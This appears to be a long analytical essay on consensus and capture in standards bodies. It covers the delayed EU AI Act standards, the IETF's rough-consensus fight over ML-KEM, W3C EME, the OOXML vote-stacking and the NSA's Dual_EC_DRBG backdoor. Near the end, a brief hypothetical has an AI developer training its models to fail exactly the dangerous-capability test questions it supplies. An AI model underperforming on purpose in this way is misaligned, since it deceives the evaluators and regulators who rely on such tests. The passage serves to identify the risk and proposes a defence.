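The 75 per cent threshold alone did not cause the deadlock. At the same round of meetings, an IEEE group working on faster Wi-Fi unanimously agreed on a compromise draft, according to Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006). Some participants complained that an Intel-led group had held up the draft for two months without much reason, but that delay was short compared with three years.

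### The AI Act's missed deadlines

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the August deadline set in the updated request of June 2025. By October 2026, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had been published as a harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research.

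Disagreement was one cause of the delay. Kroet reports in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that CEN and CENELEC gave the need for consensus among European stakeholders as a reason for continuing into 2026. Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says agreement on key topics often proved difficult, and describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. In the war of attrition model, more rival proposals lengthen the expected delay because all the sponsors but one have to concede.

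Leon Smith lists other causes that would have slowed even a committee in perfect agreement. The standards were complex and numerous, the organisations had limited resources, and the Commission wanted requirements in areas with no established practice. But novelty can't fully explain why European standards are late. The revision of the EU's cement standard has been under way for more than ten years, and manufacturers of radio equipment didn't get harmonised cybersecurity standards until 2025.

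The original schedule was also very short, at 23 months. The IETF took longer than that on average to produce a standard between 1993 and 2003, even though it does not need to consult 34 national bodies or hold two ballots. The IEC reported in 1991 that its standards took 87 months on average. By 1999, when the IEC was advertising that it had become faster, only a fifth of its standards took less than three years.

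The quality management standard shows roughly how long the procedure takes by itself. The enquiry, voting and assessment took a year after the working group agreed unanimously in October 2025. Conflict is more likely to have delayed the risk management standard, which drew hundreds of requests for reconsideration, but nobody outside the committee can say how many of those requests came from members who were holding out and how many pointed to real mistakes.

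### Whether postponement made holding out cheaper

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. As the standards fell behind, some governments called for a freeze on parts of the Act. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, they argued that companies could not comply without clear technical benchmarks.

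In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under this proposal, the duties would have begun some time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids to compliance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The regulation that the Parliament and the Council adopted, in force since July 2026, drops that condition and starts the duties on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

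In the two-firm model, postponing the legal duties reduces the harm to each firm of waiting for a standard. A provider suffers most from the lack of a standard once it has legal duties and must work out its own way of proving compliance. Suppose a year without a standard does each firm no harm before the duties begin and one unit of harm afterwards. Neither firm has a reason to concede before the duties begin, and they are expected to take three years to agree after that. Postponing the duties by 16 months therefore postpones the expected agreement by 16 months.

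The November proposal would have created a stronger incentive to delay, because a company that disliked the duties could have postponed them, up to the latest permitted date, by delaying the standard. Fixed dates remove this incentive as long as companies believe the dates won't change. But legislators have now moved the dates once because the standards were late, and a company that expects them to do so again has the same reason to delay the standard.

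Postponing the duties also changes which side has more to lose from a deadlock. Until the duties apply, a trade union that wants strict rules for hiring software has more to lose than the software's suppliers, so it has more reason to accept a compromise. The later dates may therefore have weakened the standards as well as delayed them.

All of this is inferred from a model, and there is little evidence that postponement slowed the committee. CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines before the Commission made its proposal, so the proposal cannot have caused the original delay. The expectation of a postponement might have contributed, since Leon Smith mentions earlier claims that the Commission was considering one. But no public record shows a delegation holding out because it expected more time.

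Work on the quality management and cybersecurity standards also continued after November 2025. CADE reports that several standards were due by April 2027, before the new starting dates but well after the old one for hiring and similar uses. In October 2025, a month before the proposal, CEN and CENELEC had adopted measures to speed up the work, so the measures and the proposal could each have contributed to any change in pace since then.

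Simcoe's method could help separate bargaining from other causes of delay in JTC 21. The committee writes technical reports, which contain no requirements, as well as standards that will carry a presumption of conformity. Companies have much less reason to fight over the reports. If the standards slowed down after November 2025 and the reports did not, that would suggest that members were using the extra time to bargain. The comparison would be rough because there are few documents of either kind and the technical board had already postponed new projects outside the Commission's request.

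## Who decides that rough consensus exists

A committee that does not need unanimity can end a long dispute by overruling whoever still objects. If it votes, the ballot shows whether enough members support doing so. Under rough consensus, the IETF's rule, the working group chair decides whether there is enough agreement, and there is no later ballot in which members could reject the result.

### From discussion to publication

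*IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (RFC 2418; Bradner, 1998) sets out the basic rule. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains how chairs should apply it, but is advice and does not replace the rule.

A draft usually goes through these steps:

1. The chairs ask whether the working group wants to adopt the draft, which often starts as the work of one or two people.
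2. Participants discuss it at meetings and on a public mailing list. Final decisions are supposed to happen on the list.
3. The chair may ask for a show of hands or a hum to find out where opinion lies.
4. When discussion has run its course, the chair "calls" the consensus by declaring what the group has decided.
5. The chairs issue a working group last call, which gives participants a final chance to object before the draft leaves the group.
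6. An area director, one of the managers responsible for a field such as security, reviews the draft. The whole IETF then gets its own last call, and the steering group holds its ballot.

Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal, first to the chairs, then to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate oversight committee.

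Humming is the best-known part of the procedure. The chair asks supporters of each option to hum, and the volume roughly indicates how much support each option has without recording who supports it. Resnick wants chairs to use the result only to decide where to start the discussion. If option A gets the louder hum, the chair can ask its opponents what is wrong with it. Some groups have tossed a coin to choose the starting point. A hum makes a poor vote because some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result.

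Under Bradner's rule, the "dominant view" of the group should prevail, but volume and persistence do not make a view dominant. Support from 51 per cent of the group is too little for rough consensus, and 99 per cent is more than enough. The chair decides whether support between those figures is sufficient.

### Answering an objection without accepting it

Resnick calls an objection "addressed" once the group has understood it, considered it and given a reason for its decision, and "accommodated" only if the group changes the draft in response. Rough consensus requires the group to address every objection, but not to accommodate every one.

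Suppose a group is writing a test for hiring software, and one participant points out that the test ignores applicants with gaps in their careers. If nobody replies, there is no consensus, even if a hundred people write that the draft is ready. If the group replies that including these applicants would double the cost of the test, and nearly everyone thinks the saving justifies leaving them out, the chair can declare rough consensus, because the group has addressed the objection even though the test hasn't changed.

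Resnick gives an extreme example in which five people support a draft and a hundred oppose it. One expert loses an argument about an algorithm and recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to send emails supporting the rejected option. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair may still declare rough consensus because the experts have already answered the only technical point, whereas a head-count would let the company with the most employees win.

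People can stop objecting without reaching consensus. Some give up because they are tired. Others trade, with each side dropping its objection to the other's proposal so that both go into the standard. Resnick thinks technical problems are left unsolved in both cases. The WebRTC group's decision to require both video codecs came close to such a trade.

*Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) argued that Resnick's draft made fundamental changes to how the IETF worked while presenting them as clarifications. Resnick acknowledges that his document differs from earlier descriptions and that many IETF practices don't follow its principles.

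### The veto moves to the chair

A single objector can stop a draft for any reason under unanimity, as can a minority of a known size under a supermajority rule. Rough consensus instead gives this power to the chair, who decides whether an objection is still open. A lone participant with a good argument may stop a draft that a hundred people support, but only if the chair agrees that nobody has answered the argument.

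Some objections are probably easier to overrule than others. If a participant shows that an AI test gives a different result on every run, the group can't simply reply that it has thought about the problem. Resnick expects the chair to check that the outcome meets the technical requirements of the work, and an unreliable test would not. But if the participant argues that the test allows too many wrongful rejections, the group can reply that it considered the trade-off and chose differently, and the chair has little basis for calling that answer wrong.

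Critics of a weak safety measure may lose because their objection is about how much risk to accept, which is a matter of trade-offs. A company that considers a test too expensive can lose for the same reason. Which of them loses depends on what most active participants think and on who the chair is.

Chairs also influence which objections the group hears. Flater (2024) points out in *Measuring social consensus* that Bradner's rules let a chair refuse the floor to someone who is unprepared, off the subject or disruptive. Later rules allow suspensions from mailing lists. A large open group probably needs such powers, because one person can exhaust everyone else by repeating an argument. But a chair who uses them against someone may later have to decide whether that person's objection received a fair hearing.

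Several things limit what a chair can do. Discussions take place in public, so outsiders can compare the chair's decision with what people wrote. Resnick says objectors should receive a reasoned explanation, and that a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal. Area directors appoint chairs and can replace them. A nominating committee chooses the area directors, and the IETF draws most of the committee's voting members by lot from volunteers.

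Appeals are a weaker check than they may seem, because they go first to people who work closely with the chairs. The dispute over post-quantum encryption tested nearly all of these limits.

### Stand-alone ML-KEM

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a secret key. They have usually done this with elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, so someone who records encrypted traffic today might be able to read it later. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard for ML-KEM, a method meant to resist quantum computers.

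A hybrid key exchange uses ML-KEM and an elliptic curve together, and the key stays secret as long as either one remains unbroken. Stand-alone ML-KEM drops the elliptic curve, so if someone later found a serious weakness in ML-KEM, they might be able to read every recorded connection that relied on it alone.

The IETF's TLS group, which maintains the protocol for secure connections, prefers hybrids. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, an email discussion among cryptographers, Huitema (2026) emphasised that the group had already settled this question. It was still arguing over whether to publish a specification for stand-alone ML-KEM as well. In the same discussion, Dukhovni (2026) defended publication because it would give people who choose stand-alone ML-KEM a stable description of how to use it.

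#### The decision to adopt the draft

In April 2025, after a two-week adoption call, Sean Turner (2025), one of the group's three chairs, announced that there seemed to be consensus to adopt the draft. Another chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and recused herself from the decision.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked how the chairs had reached this conclusion. He complained that nobody had given an engineering justification for the stand-alone option, and that accepting it would leave the group with no principled reason to refuse methods chosen by other governments. The chairs replied that there was "clearly sufficient interest to work on this draft", which Bernstein called ambiguous. Another participant, David Adrian (2025), cited Resnick's document and asked whether Bernstein wanted his objections to count as a veto.

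Both sides of a dispute over consensus could find support in Resnick's RFC 7282. Resnick gives no objector a veto, but expects the chair to explain why an objection has been answered. Interest in a draft shows that people will work on it, which may be enough reason to begin, but it does not answer an argument against the draft.

Bernstein took the matter to the area directors in June with *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). According to the IETF's response (2025), Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, declined a week later to process it as a valid complaint. Bernstein sent a nearly identical version to the steering group in August, then filed a revised complaint in October, which Wouters refused because it was not in the required format. Wouters had already reviewed the responses to the adoption call when he answered Bernstein's first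 questions, and found clear consensus. That autumn, at the steering group's request, he evaluated the call again and still agreed with the chairs.

Bernstein then turned to the IAB. In an October appeal published on his website, cr.yp.to (2025), he argued that US antitrust law requires standards bodies to provide an appeals process. He also read the IETF's rules to mean that if the steering group refused to consider the content of a complaint, he could appeal only that refusal to the IAB. On that reading, an objector can go through every level of appeal without anyone above the steering group deciding whether the chairs were right.

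#### Three last calls

A last call in November 2025 ended without consensus, although Salowey (2025), Turner's co-chair, reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged. A significant number wanted changes first, and a few did not want it published at all. The chairs sent the draft back to its author and asked for text on the reasons to prefer hybrids.

John Mattsson of Ericsson argued for the stand-alone version in that call by pointing out that some network equipment drops a connection if the browser's opening message does not fit into one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs 800 bytes for its key, while the main hybrid needs 1,216. The elliptic curve adds only 32 bytes. The rest of the difference comes from the hybrid's larger version of ML-KEM, so a hybrid built on the smallest version would also have fitted. Mattsson would have accepted one,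 but thought it would take years to reach widely used software.

The group held a second last call in February 2026. Nadim Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to treat his opposition as a "blocking objection", and Adrian replied that rough consensus does not work by veto. Bernstein (2026) later counted 22 objectors. After this call the group changed some of the rules around the draft. It decided to forbid reusing keys between connections, and marked the main hybrid "Recommended" in the public registry of TLS methods. Bernstein accepted that the ban on reuse answered one person's objection, but no one else's.

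In June, Salowey opened a third call (*WG Last Call*, 2026), citing these changes as reasons to ask again. He also mentioned requests from other standards bodies that needed a stable document to refer to, including the IEEE's Wi-Fi group. This time the chairs promised to drop the draft if they found no rough consensus.

Repeated calls favour whoever wants a document published, because a finding of "no consensus" leads to another attempt, while a finding of consensus moves the draft forward. If each of three independent calls had a one in three chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. The actual calls were not independent, because the draft and the registry changed between them, but supporters still had to win only once. Supporters of a strict AI safety test would have the same advantage.

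Both sides also sought more supporters. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee urged cryptographers to join the list and oppose the draft, and noted that an employee of the US National Security Agency had posted there for the first time to support it. Another participant replied that the chairs could ignore newcomers. According to Gutmann (2026), the IETF now votes in practice, and both sides had tried to stack the vote. In *A plea to my seniors*, Lee complained that Bernstein was under moderation during the call because of a copyright footnote.

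#### The chairs' decision

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to go ahead. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that more people supported publication than opposed it, though Salowey wrote that raw numbers do not establish consensus. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had taken part before or had shown expertise.

Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method of weighing them. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that no particular threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release a more detailed analysis. Ivezic runs a quantum security consultancy and thinks the group was right to publish, but criticises this reply. In Ivezic's view, giving a fraction had invited people to ask how the chairs chose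 the experts, and the chairs had not explained why they considered each main objection answered.

The draft then moved quickly. The IETF's steering group (the IESG) issued a *Last Call* inviting comments from the whole organisation until 13 August. Melnikov (2026), who reviewed the draft for the IETF's security directorate, judged it ready. The record for *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) shows that by October the draft had cleared the steering group and was waiting for the editors who prepare documents for publication. The IAB had answered one of Bernstein's appeals in January and denied another on 30 June.

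The objectors failed to stop Connolly's draft but did affect its status. It will be informational, not a standard, and the registry will mark its methods "N" under "Recommended", which means the IETF has not said whether they are suitable. The specification for hybrids, Kwiatkowski (2026), came out as a standards-track document. Connolly's draft also gained a warning about weak random number generators after Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM can reveal a generator's raw output to the other party. The warning cites research on Dual Elliptic Curve, the suspect component that ISO stopped supporting.

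Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed publication, worried that readers would take any IETF document as an endorsement, regardless of its registry entry. AI standards face a similar risk. A company could advertise that it follows an ISO/IEC document on AI testing, and few customers would check whether the document contains requirements or only guidance.

A veto would have given users only limited protection, because software with stand-alone ML-KEM was already in use and the registry already contained its code numbers. Developers could have kept using it without an IETF document, though with less guidance. The objectors were mainly contesting the IETF's approval, which matters most to buyers who rely on it.

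### Attempts to measure consensus

The emails are public, so anyone can try to count the opinions in them. In the ML-KEM dispute, people used different methods and counted different groups.

| Call | Who assessed it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, April 2025 | Wouters | Clear consensus, based on 67 responses |
| First last call, November 2025 | The chairs | Largest number for publication unchanged, but no consensus |
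| Second last call, February 2026 | Lee, an opponent | 21 for publication, 22 against |
| Third last call, June to July 2026 | The chairs | "Roughly 7/10" support among established participants and experts |

The result depends partly on how the person counting treats conditional answers. Someone who supports publication only after a change could count as a supporter, an opponent or neither. In an April 2026 complaint on cr.yp.to, Bernstein argued that Wouters had overstated support in the adoption call and understated the opposition. Part of his reasoning was that only responses sent during the specified period should count.

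Flater, who works at NIST, treats voting as a way to measure consensus, much as a thermometer replaces a vague sense of hot and cold. If Y people vote yes and N vote no, the measure is

p = Y/(Y + N).

The group also chooses a threshold T above one half. There is consensus for the proposal if p is at least T, consensus against it if p is at most 1 − T, and no consensus in between. With T at two thirds, Lee's count gives p = 21/43, or 49 per cent, so the group had no consensus. The chairs' later figure of 70 per cent would meet the threshold.

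If the threshold T were three quarters, the same 70 per cent would fail. If the other 30 per cent were all opposed, the draft would also fail an ISO/IEC ballot on an International Standard, which allows no more than a quarter of votes against. The IETF has never set a threshold, so agreement on the count would not have ended the argument.

Flater hopes that measuring support will persuade the losing side that it has little. The ML-KEM figure had the opposite effect, probably because the chairs gave a number without a method that others could repeat. Publishing a method would have let critics check the count, but it would also have shown both camps what kind of supporters to recruit.

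A count of individuals can also hide how many of them share an employer. In *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks*, Weyrauch and Winzen (2021) studied co-authorship of IETF documents over four decades and found that by 2018 six companies supplied more than 35 per cent of authors. Authorship is not the same as support in a last call, but the finding suggests that ten emails in favour may represent far fewer than ten independent interests.

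Silence is even harder to interpret. Flater cites a study by Andersson and colleagues of a Swedish committee working on ISO information security standards. Most participants stayed silent, and a small group of active members decided when resistance to a proposal was too strong to ignore. The committee worked under ISO's definition of consensus, so the problem is not unique to the IETF. It may well arise in the committees that write AI standards, where many delegates follow dozens of drafts at once.

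In July 2026, the month of the ML-KEM decision, the draft *Making Decisions in the IETF* (2026) set out to describe the procedure in more detail. One reason given in a later version is that the IETF's decisions increasingly affect people who do not take part in making them.

### AI Preferences

The IETF's AI Preferences group (AIPREF) has had to judge consensus on a question about AI. The IETF chartered it in early 2025 to let publishers and other website owners state how AI developers may use their content. The group has to agree on a vocabulary of uses, such as training a model, and on a way to attach a preference to content, either in a site's robots.txt file (which tells automated visitors what they may collect) or in the data a server sends with each page.

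The hardest problem has been distinguishing search from AI. Many publishers want to appear in search results but don't want their articles used to generate answers that replace a visit to their site. Search companies reply that search engines have used machine learning for years, and that a signal separating the two could be impossible to follow. AI developers also have reason to resist broad categories, since a publisher who wants to refuse one use might end up refusing many.

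These disagreements are about money and control as much as engineering, which makes Resnick's test hard to apply. A publisher can understand why a search company wants a broad definition of search and still reject the definition. If the chairs treated that objection as addressed, they would in effect be deciding which business bears the loss.

The charter set an August 2025 target for finishing the main documents. The chairs, Suresh Krishnan and Mark Nottingham, who had also led the HTTP group during the argument over encryption, let the date pass without declaring consensus on the vocabulary, and the group kept meeting. Delay benefits companies that already collect the content, because without a common signal publishers have to rely on blocking individual crawlers, contracts or the courts. A premature decision could have been worse for publishers if it had defined search so broadly that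 they could not refuse AI uses without disappearing from search results.

The charter excludes technical enforcement, so even a finished standard would depend on AI companies choosing to respect it, as Do Not Track depended on advertisers, unless a law or contract made the preferences binding. The group's work concerns control over data and would do little about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

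### Encrypted Media Extensions

When W3C members formally objected to a proposal, the organisation's director, web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, used to make the final decision on whether it could go ahead. The hardest test of this arrangement was Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface that lets a browser play films protected by copy-control software. Its backers included Netflix, Google and Microsoft.

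The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, objected for several reasons, including the legal risk to security researchers. Laws such as the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restrict bypassing copy controls, so a researcher who looked for flaws in the software might be sued. As a compromise, the EFF proposed that W3C members promise not to use these laws against people doing legitimate work such as security research, but the members did not agree.

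In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections. The objectors had wanted the W3C to require companies to agree not to use the laws against security and privacy researchers, but the W3C only recommended this.

The EFF gathered enough support among members to force a vote on the decision, in the first such appeal in the W3C's history. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted to overturn it and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME as a standard, and the EFF resigned the same day.

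A simple majority was enough. Excluding abstentions, 65 per cent of votes supported the decision and 35 per cent opposed it, so the same votes would have failed both of ISO/IEC's tests for an International Standard. A higher threshold might have forced EME's backers to accept the promise to researchers. But the major browsers already supported EME and the companies could have continued without the W3C, so the objectors' bargaining power was limited to the value of the W3C's approval.

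The case resembles a current question in AI safety, because outside researchers who test AI models may also fear legal action or losing their accounts. A standard could require developers to protect these researchers. If developers already sell their models without that protection, the researchers' supporters would be in much the same position as the EFF.

In 2023 the W3C transferred the director's power over formal objections to a council made up of its chief executive and the members of two boards, one for technical architecture and one that advises on management. The council tries to reach consensus and can vote if it fails. An objector no longer depends on one person's judgement, but the W3C's member organisations elect most of the board members, and in 2017 a majority of the organisations that voted supported EME.

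## How membership and drafting are captured

A chair can judge consensus only among the people who turn up. A committee is captured when one interest controls its decisions at the expense of the interests the standard should serve. Companies and governments have tried to do this by recruiting extra voters, taking over drafting and the running of meetings, and staying until their opponents ran out of time or money.

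Extra voters matter most where a standards body counts votes and lets newcomers join. They should matter less under rough consensus, at least as Resnick reads it, because a hundred emails can't outweigh an unanswered argument. Whoever controls the draft can get around any voting rule, even unanimity, because members can only veto what they notice. Outlasting opponents works best where a committee looks for "sustained" opposition, because an objection lapses once nobody is there to maintain it.

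### How many recruits it takes

A high approval threshold makes it easier to block a text by recruiting voters than to pass one. Suppose 25 organisations vote on a standard for testing AI systems under a 75 per cent rule, with 20 in favour and 5 against. The standard passes. If the opponents recruit two more voters, it fails, because 20 out of 27 is only 74 per cent. To pass a weak text of their own against the same 20 organisations, the original five opponents would need 55 recruits, for a total of 60 votes.

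Under a simple majority, the opponents would need 15 recruits to block the standard and 16 to pass their own. A supermajority rule therefore makes it hard to pass a standard by recruiting members but easy to block one, which favors a company that wants no testing requirement.

Membership rules can limit a company's ability to recruit supporters. IEEE restricts each interest category to a third of the balloting group. CEN and CENELEC have a fixed list of member countries, so a company can't recruit new ones, though it can join the national committees that decide how countries vote. At ISO and IEC, a country that has never worked on a subject can become a participating member, and several did in 2007.

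### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format used for Microsoft Word's .docx documents. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which submitted it to ISO and IEC for a fast-track vote. Some governments wanted their documents in standardised formats, so Microsoft had much to gain from approval. IBM backed a rival format, OpenDocument, which was already an ISO/IEC standard, and campaigned against approving Office Open XML.

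The joint committee JTC 1 held the vote. In *ooXML*, an email to other Internet Society chapters, Leenaars counted 30 "original" committee members. By the time the five-month ballot closed on 2 September 2007, the committee had 41 participating members.

The draft failed both of ISO's tests that September but passed them in March 2008, after national bodies had a chance to change their votes:

| Test | Limit | September 2007 | March 2008 |
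|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Negative votes among all national bodies | No more than 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In the first ballot, one country switching from no to yes would have satisfied the limit on negative votes. Meeting the other test would have required five participating members to switch.

Leenaars found that 14 of the original 30 members had voted no, which leaves only one negative vote among the 11 newcomers. If the other ten all voted yes, the original members opposed the draft by 14 votes to 7. The newcomers would then have raised support among participating members from 33 to 53 per cent, still too little for the draft to pass.

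#### The Swedish vote

Recruitment was easier to see in the Swedish standards institute's working group, which voted 25 to 6 for approval in August 2007, with 3 abstentions. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, had joined shortly before the vote by paying the participation fee. If 20 of the yes votes came from these companies, the other members voted 6 to 5 against approval.

A Microsoft employee had written to partner companies encouraging them to join and suggesting they would receive marketing support in return. Microsoft acknowledged the message and said it had withdrawn the offer. The institute annulled the vote a few days later because one participant had voted more than once, not because companies had joined at the last minute, which broke no rule. The institute had no time to hold another vote, so Sweden abstained.

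The draft would have failed even if Sweden had voted yes. Negative votes would have been 18 of 70, or 25.7 per cent, and the draft would still not have met the participating members' test.

#### From rejection to approval

National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments with their votes. According to EDRi's *OOXML*, the standards organisations of New Zealand and France suggested publishing the specification as a technical report, which would have allowed more time to work on it. Instead, delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle the comments on a draft of roughly 6,000 pages.

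Ecma had proposed more than 1,000 responses to the comments. The delegates could discuss only a minority, and decided most of the rest in a single written vote in which many delegations abstained. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their position on the whole draft, and ISO (2008) announced that they had approved it.

The two sides described the result differently. Microsoft's *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008) emphasised that 86 per cent of the voting national bodies were in favour. The OpenDoc Society's *News flash* (2008), written by supporters of the rival format, called this the "very minimum of support" and listed China, India, Brazil, Canada and South Africa among the opponents. Microsoft's percentage was correct, but it counted all voting national bodies, not just participating members. If three participating members had switched from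 yes to no, support among participating members would have been 21 of 32, or 66 per cent, just under two thirds.

Whether the newcomers decided the outcome depends on how they voted in March. If all 11 voted yes, the draft would have failed without them, with 13 of 21 votes, or 62 per cent. If nine voted yes and two voted no, the draft would have passed without them, with 15 of 21. Established members including Britain, Japan and South Korea also changed from no to yes. They may have responded to lobbying, improvements in the text, or both.

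Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. To proceed, the appeals needed support from two thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC technical boards. They failed, according to the August 2008 announcement reproduced in Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*. The supermajority requirement, which had helped opponents during the ballot, now made the decision harder to overturn. EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO* reported that the European Commission's competition department had asked several national bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities.

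The influx of members also harmed unrelated work. New countries had joined SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, as well. Some stopped voting after the Office Open XML ballot, and several of the subcommittee's other ballots failed because too few members took part.

An increase in members is not capture in itself, because a country whose offices store documents in a format has a legitimate interest in it, even if its standards body has never sent anyone to a meeting. The Swedish case is better evidence of capture, because most of the new voters joined just in time for one decision and one company had encouraged them to do so. The same could happen with an AI testing standard at ISO/IEC or in a national committee, especially if the vote looked close.

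### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA got a suspect random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), into three sets of standards without needing extra voters. Software uses the unpredictable numbers it produces to make encryption keys. Dual EC later made delegates suspicious of Simon and Speck.

#### How the back door could work

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward and find the number. The generator repeats two steps:

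1. It computes sQ and releases the result's x-coordinate, without the first 16 bits, as its output.
2. It computes sP and uses that result's x-coordinate as the next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. This person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

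d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

whose x-coordinate is the next secret number. The following output shows which guess was right. From then on, this person can predict everything the generator produces, including the numbers behind encryption keys. To anyone without d, the points look perfectly ordinary.

The NSA supplied P and Q. It could have ruled out a hidden d by deriving them with a public procedure, but it did not.

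#### How it entered the standards

The NSA contributed Dual EC to a committee that was writing a standard on random-number generators for X9, the ANSI-accredited developer of standards for American banks. NIST worked on the same project and used the project's drafts for federal guidance. ISO and IEC included Dual EC in ISO/IEC 18031 in 2005, NIST published it in Special Publication 800-90 in 2006, and the X9 standard followed in 2007.

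Several people noticed problems before the last of these standards appeared. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, a contractor who worked on the text, replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q verifiably and did not want the matter discussed publicly. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the cryptography company Certicom, both took part in the X9 work. In January 2005 they filed a patent application that described how someone could use such points to recover keys, and how to choose points that prevented this.

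In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, and separately Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that the output was not quite random. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference, without accusing anyone of having built one.

NIST left the Dual EC generator in place. In September 2013 the New York Times reported on classified memos leaked by Snowden that appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to one memo, the agency had eventually become the standard's "sole editor". That month NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revision. ISO also withdrew its support.

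#### Why consensus did not stop it

Dual EC was one of four generators in NIST's document and much slower than the others, so members who disliked it expected few people to use it. They had little reason to spend months opposing an option they could ignore, and consensus gives objectors power only if someone is willing to keep objecting.

A partial remedy also weakened the case for opposition. The NIST document described how users could generate their own points, which would have removed the danger. But products that needed federal certification had to use the published points, so most of the risk remained.

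Dual EC was optional, but the security company RSA made it the default in a popular software kit. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to do so. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

Committee members also could not easily test their suspicion. They could show that a back door was possible, but only someone who knew d could prove that it existed. Other members had come to rely on the expertise of the body with the best-informed experts, which also had the most to hide.

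NIST's advisory committee asked seven outside experts to review NIST's cryptographic standards work, and published its report in July 2014. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions better and remain free to reject the NSA's advice. American law required NIST to consult the NSA, but not to agree with it. These proposals dealt with expertise and the drafting process. A higher voting threshold would have made a difference only if more members had been willing to vote no.

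A similar weakness could enter an AI standard through test material. An AI developer could supply the fixed questions for one of four permitted tests of dangerous capabilities after training its models to fail exactly those questions. Other members might see nothing wrong with the standard's text. This risk would be lower if an outside body chose the questions by a method others could check and replaced them regularly.

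### Who sits on JTC 21

Even the basic facts about membership are disputed for the EU's AI standards. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21 or whom others described as involved. The search was mainly on LinkedIn. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

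The European Commission initially acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (8 January 2025) that industry still made up the majority of participants. It added that more than 200 experts had registered and that no official statistics existed.

A year later the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Its evidence was a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Only participants and a few officials can see the results, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or which interests they declared.

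The figures can differ without anyone having lied, and one likely reason is how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies, while an independent consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". If the 29 of the observatory's 143 people whom it did not place in any of these groups work for public authorities or similar bodies, then 65 people, or 45 per cent, are outside industry when all 24 consultants are counted with industry. The share passes half if seven of the consultants describe themselves as independent, and reaches 62 per cent if all of them do.

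The two counts also covered different people. If 200 experts had registered by January 2025, the observatory missed at least 57. Depending on who the missing people were, the share of companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. People who advertise committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical, since a consultant gains more from the publicity than a civil servant does. The questionnaire results would also be skewed if some groups were more likely to respond. Membership may also have changed between the two counts.

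Better affiliation data would resolve most of the uncertainty about whom the experts represent. The platform records which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that it held no documents showing affiliations. Even a complete list of employers would not identify the consultants' clients, which they don't have to declare publicly.

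#### From experts to national votes

Each group's share of the experts matters mostly during drafting, since national bodies cast the votes. Industry's position looks stronger in those national bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies supplied more than half of the members of the AI committees in France and Britain, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society supplied 4 per cent of the French members and 2 of the 89 British members.

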